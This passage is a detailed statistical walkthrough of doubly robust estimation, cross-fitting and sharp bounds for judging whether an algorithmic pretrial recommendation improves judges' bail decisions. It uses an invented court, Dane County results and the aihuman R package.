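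Suppose the fitted models predict that, if the judge sees the recommendation, people like this one have a 20% chance of cash bail and, if released, a 25% chance of offending. Then m(1, x) = 0.80 × (0.50 − 1) = −0.40. If the judge doesn't see the recommendation, the chance of cash bail is 25% and the chance that a released person offends is 20%, so m(0, x) = 0.75 × (0.40 − 1) = −0.45.

The actual value of W is 1, because the judge released someone who offended. The scores are

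- φ(1) = −0.40 + (1 / 0.5) × (1 − (−0.40)) = −0.40 + 2.80 = 2.40
- φ(0) = −0.45, with no correction because the case was not in the unshown group

and the difference is 2.85.

The paper writes the score in a longer form that splits the prediction error in two:

W − m(z, x) = (1 + ℓ)(1 − D)(Y − m_Y) − {(1 + ℓ)m_Y − ℓ}(D − m_D)

The first part is how far the outcome differed from its prediction, and the second is how far the decision differed from its own. Here they are 1.50 and −0.10, which add up to the same 1.40. Nearly all of the correction comes from the new offence, because a signature bond was already the likely decision.

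A difference of 2.85 can't be the effect of the recommendation on this case. At ℓ = 1 a decision costs either 0 or 1, so the true effect on any one case is −1, 0 or 1. If the judge would have released this person anyway, the effect is 0. The score is so large because one case stands in for two, and because nobody observed what the judge would have done without the recommendation. With the same predictions, the other possible results would have produced these differences:

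| What happened | W | φ(1) − φ(0) if shown | φ(1) − φ(0) if unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 1 | 2.85 | −2.85 |
| Released and did not offend | −1 | −1.15 | 1.15 |
| Cash bail | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |

If the models are right, the average over many cases like this one is m(1, x) − m(0, x) = 0.05. None of the six numbers is close to 0.05. Their standard deviation is about 1.54, around 30 times the average, and it would take about 3,650 such cases to distinguish an average of 0.05 from zero with a 95% interval. So it makes no sense to sort cases by their individual scores and withhold the recommendation from those with the highest ones, because that would mostly pick out people who offended after the judge saw a recommendation, and nobody can identify them at the time of the hearing. The scores are useful only as averages, over all cases or over a group that an analyst can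 define beforehand.

### Variance and confidence interval

Write β̂ for the average of φ(1) − φ(0) across n cases and β for the true risk difference. Theorem 2 in the paper shows that, in large samples, β̂ has an approximately normal distribution centred on β, with variance V/n. The estimate of V is the ordinary variance of the score differences:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ (φ(1) − φ(0) − β̂)²

The 95% confidence interval is β̂ ± 1.96 × √(V̂/n).

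With the mean of W in each half as the prediction, V̂ for the invented court at ℓ = 1 is 2.26 and the standard error is √(2.26 / 2,000) = 0.034. The interval runs from −0.076 to 0.056, so the recommendation could be doing anything from preventing 7.6 wrong decisions per 100 cases to causing 5.6.

Theorem 2 requires the errors in the predictions and the propensity to shrink to zero as the number of cases, n, grows. Their product must shrink faster than 1/√n, so that the bias becomes negligible next to the standard error. Neither error has to shrink that fast by itself; it is enough, for example, if each shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). In a randomised trial the propensity is known, so the product is zero and the predictions can improve at any speed. The formula for V̂ also assumes that the fitted models don't depend on the cases they score, which analysts can arrange by fitting and scoring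 on different parts of the data.

According to the aihuman documentation's *R/ability_compute_stats.R*, the R package's compute_stats function calculates the simple difference in means, and its compute_stats_aipw function calculates the doubly robust estimate, also called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). Both functions stop with an error if any value of Y is missing, so the analyst has to enter 0 or 1 even for people with cash bail. Either value gives the same scores, because the code multiplies Y by 1 − D. The manual page, the aihuman documentation's *compute_stats_aipw* (2025), lists an optional input, true.pscore, for the known propensity. Anyone analysing a randomised trial should supply it, since the function otherwise uses an estimate.

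When provision is random, the difference in means is unbiased, so the only reason to add predictions is to improve precision. In the invented court, using the algorithm's recommendation to predict W reduces the standard error from 0.0336 to 0.0325. The gain was smaller in Dane County, where the models used 19 features, including age, charges and criminal history. Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports a standard error of 0.0359 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.0364 for the difference in means, with almost identical estimates of 0.0419 and 0.0420. In a trial of 1,891 cases, that improvement is equivalent to adding about 50 cases.

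## Fitting the models behind the scores

The doubly robust score requires a propensity and a prediction of W for every case. These come from fitted models, which statisticians call *nuisance models* because the estimate depends on them but the models themselves are not of interest. In the table, z is the condition and x is the set of recorded features, as before, and a is the AI recommendation.

| Model | What it predicts | Cases used to fit it | Number in the invented court |
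|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity, e(x) | Pr(Z = 1), given x | All cases | 2,000 |
| Decision model, m_D(z, x) | Pr(D = 1), given z and x | Cases in condition z | 1,000 unshown, 1,000 shown |
| Outcome model, m_Y(z, x) | Pr(Y = 1), given D = 0, z and x | Cases in condition z where the judge chose release | 780 unshown, 810 shown |
| Decision model with A, m_D(z, x, a) | Pr(D = 1), given z, x and a | Cases in condition z with recommendation a | 700 (a = 0) and 300 (a = 1) in each half |
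| Outcome model with A, m_Y(z, x, a) | Pr(Y = 1), given D = 0, z, x and a | Cases in condition z with recommendation a where the judge chose release | Unshown: 600 and 180. Shown: 650 and 160 |

Comparing the judge with and without the recommendation requires only e(x), m_D(z, x) and m_Y(z, x). Comparisons with the AI-alone system use the versions with A, and also need an extra classifier to compute bounds. Splitting the cases by A leaves some small groups. By Shin's counts, the smallest in Dane County is the 162 people who got a signature bond from a judge who had seen a recommendation of cash bail.

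### Why the outcome model can leave out people with cash bail

The outcome model uses only people the judge released, who are probably safer than the people she didn't release. In the unshown half of the invented court, 153 of the 780 released people (19.6%) offended. If half of the 220 people with cash bail would also have offended on a signature bond, the rate for all 1,000 people would be 26.3%, and the outcome model would underestimate the group's baseline risk.

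The score doesn't use everyone's baseline risk. W is 0 whenever the judge sets cash bail, so predicting it requires only the probability that she releases someone *and* the person offends (and the matching probability for people who don't offend). That is the probability of release multiplied by the probability of an offence among people released:

0.780 × 0.196 = 0.153

The product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is correct whatever the other 220 people would have done and whatever the judge's reasons for releasing people, even if she relied on affidavits that the analyst never saw. The outcome model is misleading only if someone uses it for another purpose, such as filling in the missing baseline outcomes of people with cash bail.

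For some types of case, the outcome model has very few released people to learn from, so it may predict badly. This has a limited effect on m(z, x), because its formula multiplies m_Y by the probability of release. If the judge sets cash bail in 95% of cases of some type and m_Y is wrong by 0.20 for that type, then at ℓ = 1 the prediction of W is wrong by only 0.05 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.02.

Fitting separate outcome models to the shown and unshown cases allows the offence rate among released people to differ between the two halves. The recommendation doesn't affect how people behave, but it does affect whom the judge releases, so the rates can differ. In the invented court, the rate is 19.6% in one half and 20.1% in the other. Pooling the cases would give the model a larger sample but could miss this difference.

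An analyst could also fit a single model to W directly, but separate decision and outcome models do not depend on ℓ, so the same fitted models work for every cost ratio.

### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* keeps each case out of the models that score it, while still using every case:

1. Divide the cases at random into K groups of about the same size, called folds. If someone appears in the file more than once, put all of their cases in the same fold.
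2. Set one fold aside and fit every nuisance model on the others. Each model uses only the cases it needs, so the outcome model for z = 1 uses shown cases where the judge chose release.
3. For each case in the fold set aside, predict the propensity, and predict the decision and the outcome under both conditions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other folds set aside in turn.
5. Calculate φ(1) − φ(0) for every case from these predictions, then the estimate and its standard error as before.

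With three folds, each model is fitted on two thirds of the cases. Using five or ten folds gives each model more data but takes longer. A separate R package, crossfit, runs the same kind of procedure for user-defined nuisance models.

Without cross-fitting, a flexible model can remove the correction that makes the estimator doubly robust. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) studied how to use records that include only the result of the action taken to learn which action to choose. Their models were *overparameterised*, meaning they had enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. If such a model scores the cases it was trained on, its prediction for the condition each case was in equals the observed W. The correction is a multiple of W − m, so it is zero in every case and the propensity has no effect. They prove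 that the doubly robust method is then identical to the model-only one.

Scoring the same cases used to fit the model can give a badly wrong estimate even if the propensity is correct. In the clerk's court, where the judge more often saw recommendations of cash bail, the true risk difference is −0.010. Suppose an analyst leaves the AI recommendation out of the model but includes the exact time of each hearing. A very flexible model could use the time to identify each case and reproduce its W. Suppose it predicts the average for the other condition, where the case has no W to reproduce. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is +0.082, the same wrong answer the model gives alone. With cross-fitting, the exact times don't help the model predict W in the fold set aside, so it predicts the average for each condition. The correction is no longer zero, and the estimate returns to −0.010.

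The confidence interval can also be too narrow. In the original invented court, where provision is random, the same kind of model gives the right estimate of −0.010, but its standard error is 0.017, half the correct value of 0.034. The 95% interval runs from −0.043 to 0.023, a width that would be right if the court had heard four times as many cases. Less extreme overfitting shrinks the correction and the standard error by less, which makes the problem harder to notice.

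Brandfonbrener and colleagues question whether doubly robust methods have any purpose in their setting, where the propensities are known and the models are flexible enough to include the truth. That argument seems weaker for a court with 2,000 cases, because a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities may still estimate them poorly from so little data. In a randomised trial, the doubly robust correction keeps the estimate unbiased even when the model's estimates are poor.

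### How errors in the models combine

In the proof of their Theorem 2, Ben-Michael and colleagues average the doubly robust bias over all cases. For each condition, it is the mean of

(e − ê) / ê × (m − m̂)

where the hats again mark the fitted versions. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 in every case:

| Fitted propensity, ê | Error in the prediction, m − m̂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
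| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

Halving both errors cuts the bias by more than three quarters. The formula averages the product of the two errors over cases, so errors that never occur in the same case add no bias. For example, if the propensity is wrong only for violent charges and the prediction is wrong only for shoplifting, the product is zero in every case.

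The risk difference subtracts one mean from the other, so biases of opposite sign add up. Suppose the estimated probability ê is 0.4 for being shown and 0.6 for being unshown, and the predictions for both conditions are too low by 0.10. The bias is then 0.025 in the shown mean and −0.017 in the unshown mean, so the estimated risk difference is off by 0.042. The model-only estimate would be correct, because the same error appears in both predictions and cancels. An analyst should therefore report the model-only and weighting-only estimates alongside the doubly robust one, and investigate if they differ by much more than chance would explain.

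The requirement that the product of the errors shrink faster than 1/√n is called the *product-rate condition*. In symbols, it is

(‖m_D − m̂_D‖ + ‖m_Y − m̂_Y‖) × ‖e − ê‖ = o_p(n^(−1/2))

Here ‖ ‖ is the root mean square error over all cases. The decision and outcome models both appear because W depends on both. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a weaker condition, on the combined prediction, would be enough, since errors in m_D and m_Y can partly cancel. They also require each model's largest error over all values of x to shrink to zero, but it can do so at any speed.

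The condition describes what happens as the dataset grows, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the bias is small in any particular dataset. Suppose the propensity and the prediction of W each have a root mean square error of 0.10, and the fitted propensities are around 0.5. The bias in each mean could then be as large as about 0.02. That is smaller than the standard error of 0.034 in a study of 2,000 cases. With 200,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0034, so a bias of 0.02 would be about six times as large, and the confidence interval would almost certainly miss the true value. Larger datasets therefore need more accurate models. An error that shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4) halves only when the number of cases grows 16-fold.

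### Propensities near 0 or 1

The bias formula divides by ê, so errors in small propensities cause the most bias. If the true probability is 0.05 and the fitted one is 0.02, the relative error is 1.5. An error of 0.10 in the prediction then produces a bias of 0.15, compared with 0.10 without the correction. Trials with known propensities don't have this problem, but an observational study needs several checks before anyone looks at the risk difference.

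The simplest check is to plot the fitted propensities of shown and unshown cases and look for regions with only one kind of case. The analyst can also compare the two groups' recorded features before and after weighting. In the clerk's court, 39% of shown cases have a cash bail recommendation, compared with 18% of unshown ones. After weighting each case by one over the probability of the condition it received, the share is 30% in both groups, as in the whole court. A large remaining gap in any recorded feature suggests that the propensity model is wrong.

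The *effective sample size* shows how much information the weighting loses. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the 850 unshown cases in the clerk's court, it is 769, so little is lost. If 1,000 cases had a weight of 2 and five had a weight of 100, it would be only 116, because those five would have so much influence on the result.

Analysts deal with extreme propensities by *trimming*, which can mean dropping the cases beyond a limit and drawing no conclusion about them. It helps to describe the excluded cases in terms a court can use, such as "violent felonies", because a clerk can't look up a fitted propensity.

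Others keep the cases but replace the extreme propensities with the limit, which deliberately introduces an error in ê. If the true probability is 0.005 and the analyst uses 0.01, the correction removes only half of any error in the prediction. This may be acceptable because the weight falls from 200 to 100.

No limit suits every study. *Cross-Fitting*, a documentation page for the Python package hddid, gives defaults of 0.01 and 0.99, which still allow weights of up to 100. For a court with 2,000 cases, it would be sensible to show the results with limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. If the results change a lot, the data probably don't support a conclusion about cases with estimated probabilities near 0 or 1.

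### Calibration, rare outcomes and the choice of learner

The formulas use predicted probabilities, so ranking cases correctly isn't enough. A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To check the outcome model for shown cases, we can sort the 810 people released in the invented court by their cross-fitted predictions and divide them into five groups of 162. Suppose the average prediction in the highest group is 0.30, but only 35 people (22%) offended. The gap is 0.084, compared with a typical gap of about 0.036 from chance, so the model probably overstates the risk in that group. The same check works for the decision model and the propensity. It can't test the outcome model on people with cash bail, but the formula doesn't require the model to be right about them.

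When the outcome is rare, a model has few examples of it to learn from. If only 2% of the 780 people released in the unshown half offended, there would be about 16 offenders, and with three folds each model would train on about 11 of them. It might do no better than predicting 2% for everyone. That prediction is acceptable, and in a randomised trial it only makes the estimates somewhat less precise. A common remedy in machine learning is to duplicate offenders until they make up half of the training data, but the model would then predict risks of around 50%, which ruins its calibration. It is safer to make sure that each fold has its share of offenders and to use a simpler model with fewer features.

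When the outcome is rare, the decision model may matter more than the outcome model. Suppose a type of case has a 20% chance of cash bail and a 2% chance of an offence after release. At ℓ = 1, an error of 0.05 in the chance of cash bail changes the predicted W by 0.048, while an error of 0.01 in the chance of an offence, half its true value, changes it by 0.016. This depends on the cost ratio ℓ. At ℓ = 0.02, the same error in the chance of cash bail would hardly change the prediction.

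The *learner* is the method used to fit a model, such as logistic regression, a random forest or boosted trees. With a known propensity and cross-fitting, a poor learner widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. In an observational study, it can also bias the estimate. The analyst can compare learners by how well they predict held-out cases, using a measure that penalises badly calibrated probabilities, such as the average squared error. The analyst should choose the learner before seeing any risk difference, because trying several and keeping the most favourable result would make the confidence interval invalid.

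### The fitting functions in aihuman

The R package aihuman has two functions that fit all of these models. The function compute_nuisance_functions fits the propensity and the models without A, while compute_nuisance_functions_ai fits the versions with A and refits the propensity. The user supplies Y, D, Z and a set of features called V, plus A for the second function.

The source code in aihuman's *R/ability_compute_nuisance_functions.R*, from version 1.0.0, shows how both work. The learner is gradient boosting, from the R package gbm, which adds up many small decision trees, each one fitted to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. The defaults are:

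| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| distribution | "bernoulli" | The model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no result |
| n.trees | 1,000 | The largest number of trees |
| shrinkage | 0.01 | Each tree makes only a small change to the prediction |
| interaction.depth | 1 | Each tree splits the cases once, on one feature |

After fitting 1,000 trees, the code picks how many to use. It fixes the number of folds at three. Imai and colleagues list the same defaults in the manual for version 1.0.1, released in May 2025. That version was still current on 30 September 2026, when their package page recorded a new build.

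With one split per tree, the model can't capture *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If youth matters much more for people with a previous violent conviction, the user has to raise interaction.depth or add a feature that combines the two. Shin adds a combined feature for sex and race, which also enter the Dane County models separately.

The code draws new random folds for every model, so the decision and outcome predictions for one case usually come from different splits, though both come from models fitted without that case. The folds and results change from run to run unless the user sets R's random seed. Shin supplies the fitted predictions with the package so others can reproduce the published numbers. For a new dataset, it is worth repeating the analysis with several seeds to see how much the estimate changes. The code also doesn't keep one person's cases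 in the same fold, so a dataset with repeat arrests needs different code.

Both functions predict the propensity from V alone, even if the user supplies A. In the clerk's court, a user who left the recommendation out of V would therefore get the wrong propensity. The Dane County features include the three PSA scores used to derive the recommendation. Neither function trims extreme propensities.

Each function returns the predictions under every condition and a column called pscore. In aihuman, pscore is the probability of being shown the recommendation for shown cases and the probability of being unshown for unshown cases. Shin's replication code calculates scores with compute_wts_dr, which requires the probability of being shown but uses pscore by default. In Dane County this makes no difference, because Shin supplies 0.5 for every case. In the clerk's court, an unshown case with a cash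 bail recommendation has a pscore of 0.25, so the function would give it a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33 instead of 4. Anyone adapting the code for an observational study should first replace pscore with 1 − pscore for the unshown cases.

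## Bounding how the AI would do on its own

In the invented court, the judge decides every case, with or without the algorithm's recommendation, so neither half of the trial shows how the algorithm would perform without her. The file includes its recommendation for every case, but some baseline outcomes are missing, so the algorithm's risk can't be calculated exactly. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a range for the difference in risk between the algorithm alone and the judge, and the range can be narrow enough to be useful.

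### Only disagreements matter

When the algorithm and the judge make the same decision, the cost is the same whatever the person would have done. The difference in risk therefore comes entirely from the cases where they disagree, which are of four kinds:

| Recommendation (A) | Judge's decision (D) | Baseline outcome | Cost of AI minus cost of judge | Outcome in the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | Release | Bad | −1 | Yes |
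| Cash bail | Release | Good | +ℓ | Yes |
| Release | Cash bail | Bad | +1 | No |
| Release | Cash bail | Good | −ℓ | No |

The comparison between the algorithm and the judge deciding alone starts with the 1,000 cases in which the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation. In 180 of them, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge did not impose it. Following the algorithm in those cases would have lowered the loss by 1 for each of the 63 people who offended and raised it by ℓ for each of the 117 who did not. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, this adds −0.063 + 0.117ℓ to the algorithm's risk minus the judge's.

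In the other 100 disagreements, only the judge chose cash bail, so we don't observe whether these people would have offended if released. If all 100 would have, releasing them adds 0.100 to the difference in risk (AI-alone minus human-alone). If none would have, it subtracts 0.100ℓ. The difference is therefore between −0.063 + 0.017ℓ and 0.037 + 0.117ℓ. At ℓ = 1 it is between −0.046 and 0.154, so the AI alone could make anywhere from 4.6 fewer to 15.4 more wrong decisions per 100 cases than the judge.

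The range depends on whether the AI or the human is harsher when they disagree. In Dane County, the PSA tended to be harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found 284 disagreements among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, and in 195 of them the PSA recommended cash bail while the judge chose a signature bond. The data include the baseline outcome for those 195 cases but not for the other 89.

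### How the other half narrows the range

The shown half contains information about the 100 people whose outcomes are missing. Cases were assigned to the two halves at random, so the 700 people recommended for release in each half should include about the same number of future offenders. In the shown half, the judge released 650 of the 700, and 110 of them offended. She set cash bail for the other 50, so between 110 and 160 of the 700 must be future offenders.

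The same limits apply to the unshown half, where 90 of the released people offended. So between 20 and 70 of the 100 people given cash bail would have offended if released, rather than anywhere from 0 to 100. The shown half narrows the range because the judge, after seeing the recommendations, released some people of the kind she gave cash bail in the unshown half.

If h is the share of all cases in which the algorithm recommended release, the judge set cash bail and the person would have offended, the difference in risk is

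−0.063 + 0.117ℓ + (1 + ℓ)h − 0.100ℓ

With h between 0.020 and 0.070, the lower bound is −0.043 + 0.037ℓ and the upper bound is 0.007 + 0.087ℓ. At ℓ = 1 the range is −0.006 to 0.094, half as wide as before. It still includes zero but rules out a large advantage for the algorithm.

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range follows from the data and the assumptions. Suppose that k of the 50 people with cash bail in the shown half would have offended. The two halves then have equal numbers of future offenders if k + 20 of the 100 people with cash bail in the unshown half would have offended. Any k from 0 to 50 gives a complete set of outcomes that fits all the data, so we can't rule out any value in the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues confirm the general result with a linear program, a method for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows.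 They treat the missing shares as unknowns, and the solutions match their formulas.

### The general formula

Theorem 3 in the paper gives bounds for both comparisons, with human-alone (z = 0) and with human-with-AI (z = 1). The formulas use five shares of the cases in half z with recorded features x:

- FN(z, x), where the judge releases someone who offends, as before
- FN_rel(z, x), the part of FN(z, x) where the algorithm also recommended release
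- TN_rel(z, x), where the algorithm recommended release and the judge releases someone who doesn't offend
- u(z, x), where only the algorithm chose cash bail
- v(z, x), where only the judge chose cash bail

The lower bound is

L_z(x) = (1 + ℓ) × {max over z′ of FN_rel(z′, x) − FN(z, x)} + ℓ × {u(z, x) − v(z, x)}

and the upper bound is

U_z(x) = (1 + ℓ) × {Pr(A = 0 | x) − FN(z, x) − max over z′ of TN_rel(z′, x)} + ℓ × {u(z, x) − v(z, x)}

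The theorem then averages over cases:

E[L_z(X)] ≤ R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(z)) ≤ E[U_z(X)]

Each "max over z′" compares the two halves and takes the larger share. In the invented court, released offenders with a release recommendation make up 0.090 of unshown cases and 0.110 of shown ones, so the lower bound uses 0.110. Released non-offenders with a release recommendation make up 0.510 and 0.540, so the upper bound uses 0.540. Substituting gives the same answers as before:

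- L₀ = (1 + ℓ)(0.110 − 0.153) + ℓ(0.180 − 0.100) = −0.043 + 0.037ℓ
- U₀ = (1 + ℓ)(0.700 − 0.153 − 0.540) + ℓ(0.180 − 0.100) = 0.007 + 0.087ℓ

Compared with the judge, the AI-alone system would change the share of false negatives by between −0.043 and 0.007 and raise the share of false positives by between 0.037 and 0.087. Both differences depend on h, so they rise and fall together. At least in these 2,000 cases, the algorithm burdens more people unnecessarily than the judge does, but we can't tell whether it would release more future offenders.

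When the algorithm is compared with the judge who sees the recommendation, the range is −0.053 + 0.057ℓ to −0.003 + 0.107ℓ, or 0.004 to 0.104 at ℓ = 1. This is the previous range moved up by 0.010, because the data determine the difference between the judge's risks with and without the recommendation exactly. The whole range is now above zero, so if we ignore sampling error, the judge with the recommendation makes fewer mistakes than the algorithm alone.

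It's important to bound the difference in risk directly, because subtracting the separate bounds gives too wide a range. At ℓ = 1, the risk of the AI-alone system is between 0.227 and 0.397, and the judge's risk without the recommendation is between 0.183 and 0.353. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges gives a difference between −0.126 and 0.214, more than three times as wide as the correct range. Much of the extra width comes from the 120 unshown cases where the algorithm and the judge both chose cash bail. Their missing outcomes make each risk uncertain, but these cases add the same amount to both risks, so they cancel in the difference.

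### How wide the bounds are

The width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) × E{Pr(A = 0 | X) − max over z′ of FN_rel(z′, X) − max over z′ of TN_rel(z′, X)}

In the invented court, the width of the bounds is (1 + ℓ)(0.700 − 0.110 − 0.540) = 0.050(1 + ℓ). It depends only on cases with a release recommendation, because those are the only cases where a disagreement hides the outcome. The width is the same whether we compare the algorithm with the judge alone or with the judge who sees the recommendation.

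The formula also sets a simpler limit on the range, which can't be wider than (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases in which the algorithm recommended release and the judge set cash bail. If the share differs between the two halves, the smaller one applies. In Dane County the share was 9.4% without the PSA and 7.4% with it, so at ℓ = 1 the range should be no wider than about 0.15, before allowing for sampling error. A researcher with a few months of records can use this limit to judge whether a comparison with the AI-alone system is likely to be informative.

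Recorded features can narrow the range further. Suppose we split the people recommended for release in the invented court by age:

| Age | Judge sees the recommendation? | Released and offended | Released and did not offend | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | No | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Under 30 | Yes | 50 | 215 | 35 |
| 30 or over | No | 30 | 330 | 40 |
| 30 or over | Yes | 60 | 325 | 15 |

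The rows add up to the same totals as before. Among the 300 younger people in each half, at least 60 are future offenders, based on the unshown half, and at most 85, based on the shown half. Among the 400 older people, the lower bound is 60, from the shown half, and the upper bound is 70, from the unshown half. The total number of future offenders in each half is therefore between 120 and 155, instead of between 110 and 160. At ℓ = 1, the range for the difference between AI-alone and human-alone is now 0.014 to 0.084, which no longer includes zero.

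Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026) prove in *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* that, for a wide class of bounds, finding a bound for each type of case and then averaging never gives a wider range than a single bound for all cases. The range narrows only if different halves give the tighter limit for different types, as they do here. If the shown half gave the tighter limits for both age groups, splitting by age would not narrow the range.

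### Choosing a half for each type of case

With many features, an analyst can't count outcomes within every type of case and has to use the fitted models in which A appears. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the bounds in two steps.

In the first step, a classifier picks the half that gives the tighter limit for each case. For the lower bound, it uses the half with the larger predicted chance that the judge releases someone who offends, among cases with a release recommendation. Call this chance q(z, x). It equals (1 − m_D) × m_Y, with both predictions made for half z and A = 0. The classifier uses the other half, 1 − z, if

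q(1 − z, x) ≥ q(z, x)

and half z otherwise. For the upper bound, 1 − m_Y replaces m_Y, because that limit depends on released people who didn't offend. No separate training is necessary, since the classifier only compares predictions from models the analyst has already fitted.

The second step estimates the bound that the classifier picked, with doubly robust scores like those used to compare the judge with and without the recommendation. Each probability in the formula is the average of a yes-or-no variable. For example, Y(1 − D)(1 − A) is 1 if the algorithm recommended release, the judge agreed and the person offended. With the recommendation as the only feature, this variable's predicted value among shown cases with a release recommendation is 110/700 = 0.157. A shown case with that recommendation scores 0.157 + 2 × (1 − 0.157) = 1.84 if the variable is 1 and −0.157 if it is 0. An unshown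 case with that recommendation scores 0.157, and any case with a cash bail recommendation scores 0. The average over all 2,000 cases is 0.110, as it should be.

The two steps must use different data, as they do with cross-fitting. Otherwise the estimated range is too narrow, because the larger of two noisy numbers tends to be too large. Suppose released offenders with a release recommendation truly make up 10% of cases in both halves. With 1,000 cases in each half, the larger observed share averages about 10.5%, which makes the lower bound about 0.011 too high at ℓ = 1. If the analyst picks the larger share separately within 20 types of 100 cases each, the error grows to about 0.048. The upper bound is too low for the same reason. An analyst could easily conclude that the judge beats the algorithm when the data don't show it.

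### When a wrong choice is harmless

With cross-fitting, the classifier can still pick the wrong half. In the age example, 60 of the younger people in the unshown half were released and offended, compared with 50 in the shown half. The difference is only about one standard error, so a classifier trained on similar data could easily get the order wrong. Using 50 instead of 60 reduces the lower bound from 0.014 to −0.006 at ℓ = 1.

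Each half by itself gives a valid limit, so as long as the scores are unbiased, a bad choice makes the range too wide on average and never too narrow. This can keep the analyst from reaching a conclusion, but it doesn't create a false one.

How much it costs depends on how often the two halves are close. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this with a *margin condition*. If G(X) is the difference between the two sides of the classifier's inequality, the condition requires constants C > 0 and α > 0 such that

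Pr(|G(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^α

for every t, and the same for the upper bound's classifier. A large α means that near-ties are rare.

The condition works because the classifier can make a mistake only in a near-tie, where the mistake adds little loss. Suppose the predicted gaps are off by at most 0.04 and the true gap is smaller than that in 10% of cases. The classifier can go wrong only in those cases and can lose at most 0.04 in each, so its mistakes move the average by at most 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, and the bound by at most 0.008 at ℓ = 1. If better models halve the error to 0.02 and α is 1, near-ties also become half as common, so the loss falls to a quarter.

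In general, the loss is proportional to the models' largest error raised to the power 1 + α, and the confidence interval is valid only if this loss shrinks faster than 1/√n. The largest error must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/4) when α = 1, and faster than n^(−1/3) when α = 1/2. The largest error is taken over all types of case, which makes it harder to control than the average error.

Knowing the propensity doesn't remove this requirement. When we compare the judge with and without the recommendation, the known propensity lets the correction cancel any error in the predictions. The correction does the same for each half's share here. But the choice between the halves depends on how the judge decides and how the people she releases behave, and we can't learn either from the propensity. Poor models can therefore bias the bounds even in a perfectly randomised trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues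 point out that the analyst can at least choose which features to include. More features may narrow the range, but they also make the models harder to fit. In a court with 2,000 cases, a few features that plausibly change how the judge responds to the recommendation are probably better than everything in the file.

### Exact ties

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) uses bounds of the same kind and describes the max or min in the formula as the main technical difficulty, because it makes the estimator non-smooth. The max or min of two numbers has a kink where they are equal, and the usual theory for standard errors requires a smooth function. *Debiased Machine Learning of Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Other Causal Parameters* (Semenova, 2023) gives an inference method that is insensitive, to a first approximation, to mistakes about which limit is tighter. The later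 paper by Khandamiryan and Semenova requires that exact ties have probability zero. Under that condition, the analyst can calculate the standard error as if they knew in advance which limit was tighter.

Ties could realistically occur in court. If a judge ignores the recommendation for some type of case, she makes the same decisions in both halves, and the gap for that type is exactly zero. It then doesn't matter which half is picked, but the margin condition fails because the share of cases with a gap below t no longer shrinks to zero as t does. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the standard error. Khandamiryan and Semenova expect continuously distributed features, such as past earnings in their application, to make ties unlikely. That argument is less convincing for a judge who ignores the recommendation for every shoplifter, because adding the shoplifter's exact age to the model wouldn't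 break the tie.

One safeguard is to fix the choice before looking at the outcomes, for example by using the shown half for every case. This gives a valid, though possibly wider, range without a classifier or a margin condition. Khandamiryan and Semenova describe a related approach by Ji and colleagues (2023), whose bounds may not be sharp but remain valid even if the fitted models are wrong. If the fixed-choice range and the classifier's range support the same conclusion, the analyst has little reason to worry about ties.

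### Confidence intervals for a range

Theorem 4 in the paper states that, under these conditions, each estimated bound has an approximately normal distribution around its true value in large samples. The variance of the scores gives a standard error for each bound, just as it does for the risk difference. The 95% confidence interval is

[L̂ − 1.645 × √(V̂_L / n), Û + 1.645 × √(V̂_U / n)]

where V̂_L and V̂_U are the estimated variances of the scores for the lower and upper bounds.

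The formula above uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96, following an argument by the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski. The interval is meant to contain the true difference in risk, which is a single number somewhere in the range between the bounds. If the range is wide and the true difference is at the lower bound, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, so a 5% chance of error at that end is acceptable. The same reasoning applies at the upper end. If the range is very narrow, the interval could miss in either direction, and the multiplier should be closer to 1.96. Imbens and Manski's full method makes this adjustment, but the formula here always uses 1.645.

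In the invented court at ℓ = 1, with the recommendation as the only feature, the standard errors are about 0.030 for the lower bound and 0.032 for the upper bound. The interval runs from −0.055 to 0.146. Of its 0.20 width, 0.10 comes from the missing outcomes and 0.10 from sampling error. With 200,000 cases, the interval would shrink to about −0.011 to 0.099, but it would never become narrower than the range between the two bounds. To narrow that range, the court would need recorded features that help, or a trial in which the judge agrees with the algorithm's release recommendations more often.

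### Calculating the bounds in aihuman

The function compute_bounds_aipw carries out both steps. Its manual page, aihuman's *compute_bounds_aipw* (2025), lists the inputs as Y, A, D, Z, the fitted models with and without A, the cost ratio (l01) and, optionally, the known propensity. The output has one row for the comparison with the judge alone (Z_compare = 0) and one for the judge who sees the recommendation (Z_compare = 1). Each row gives lower and upper bounds for the differences in false negatives, false positives and risk, with a standard error for every bound, but the user has to add the confidence interval. For the invented court, the bounds in the row for the judge alone would be −0.043 and 0.007 for false negatives, 0.037 and 0.087 for false positives, and −0.006 and 0.094 for the risk at ℓ = 1.

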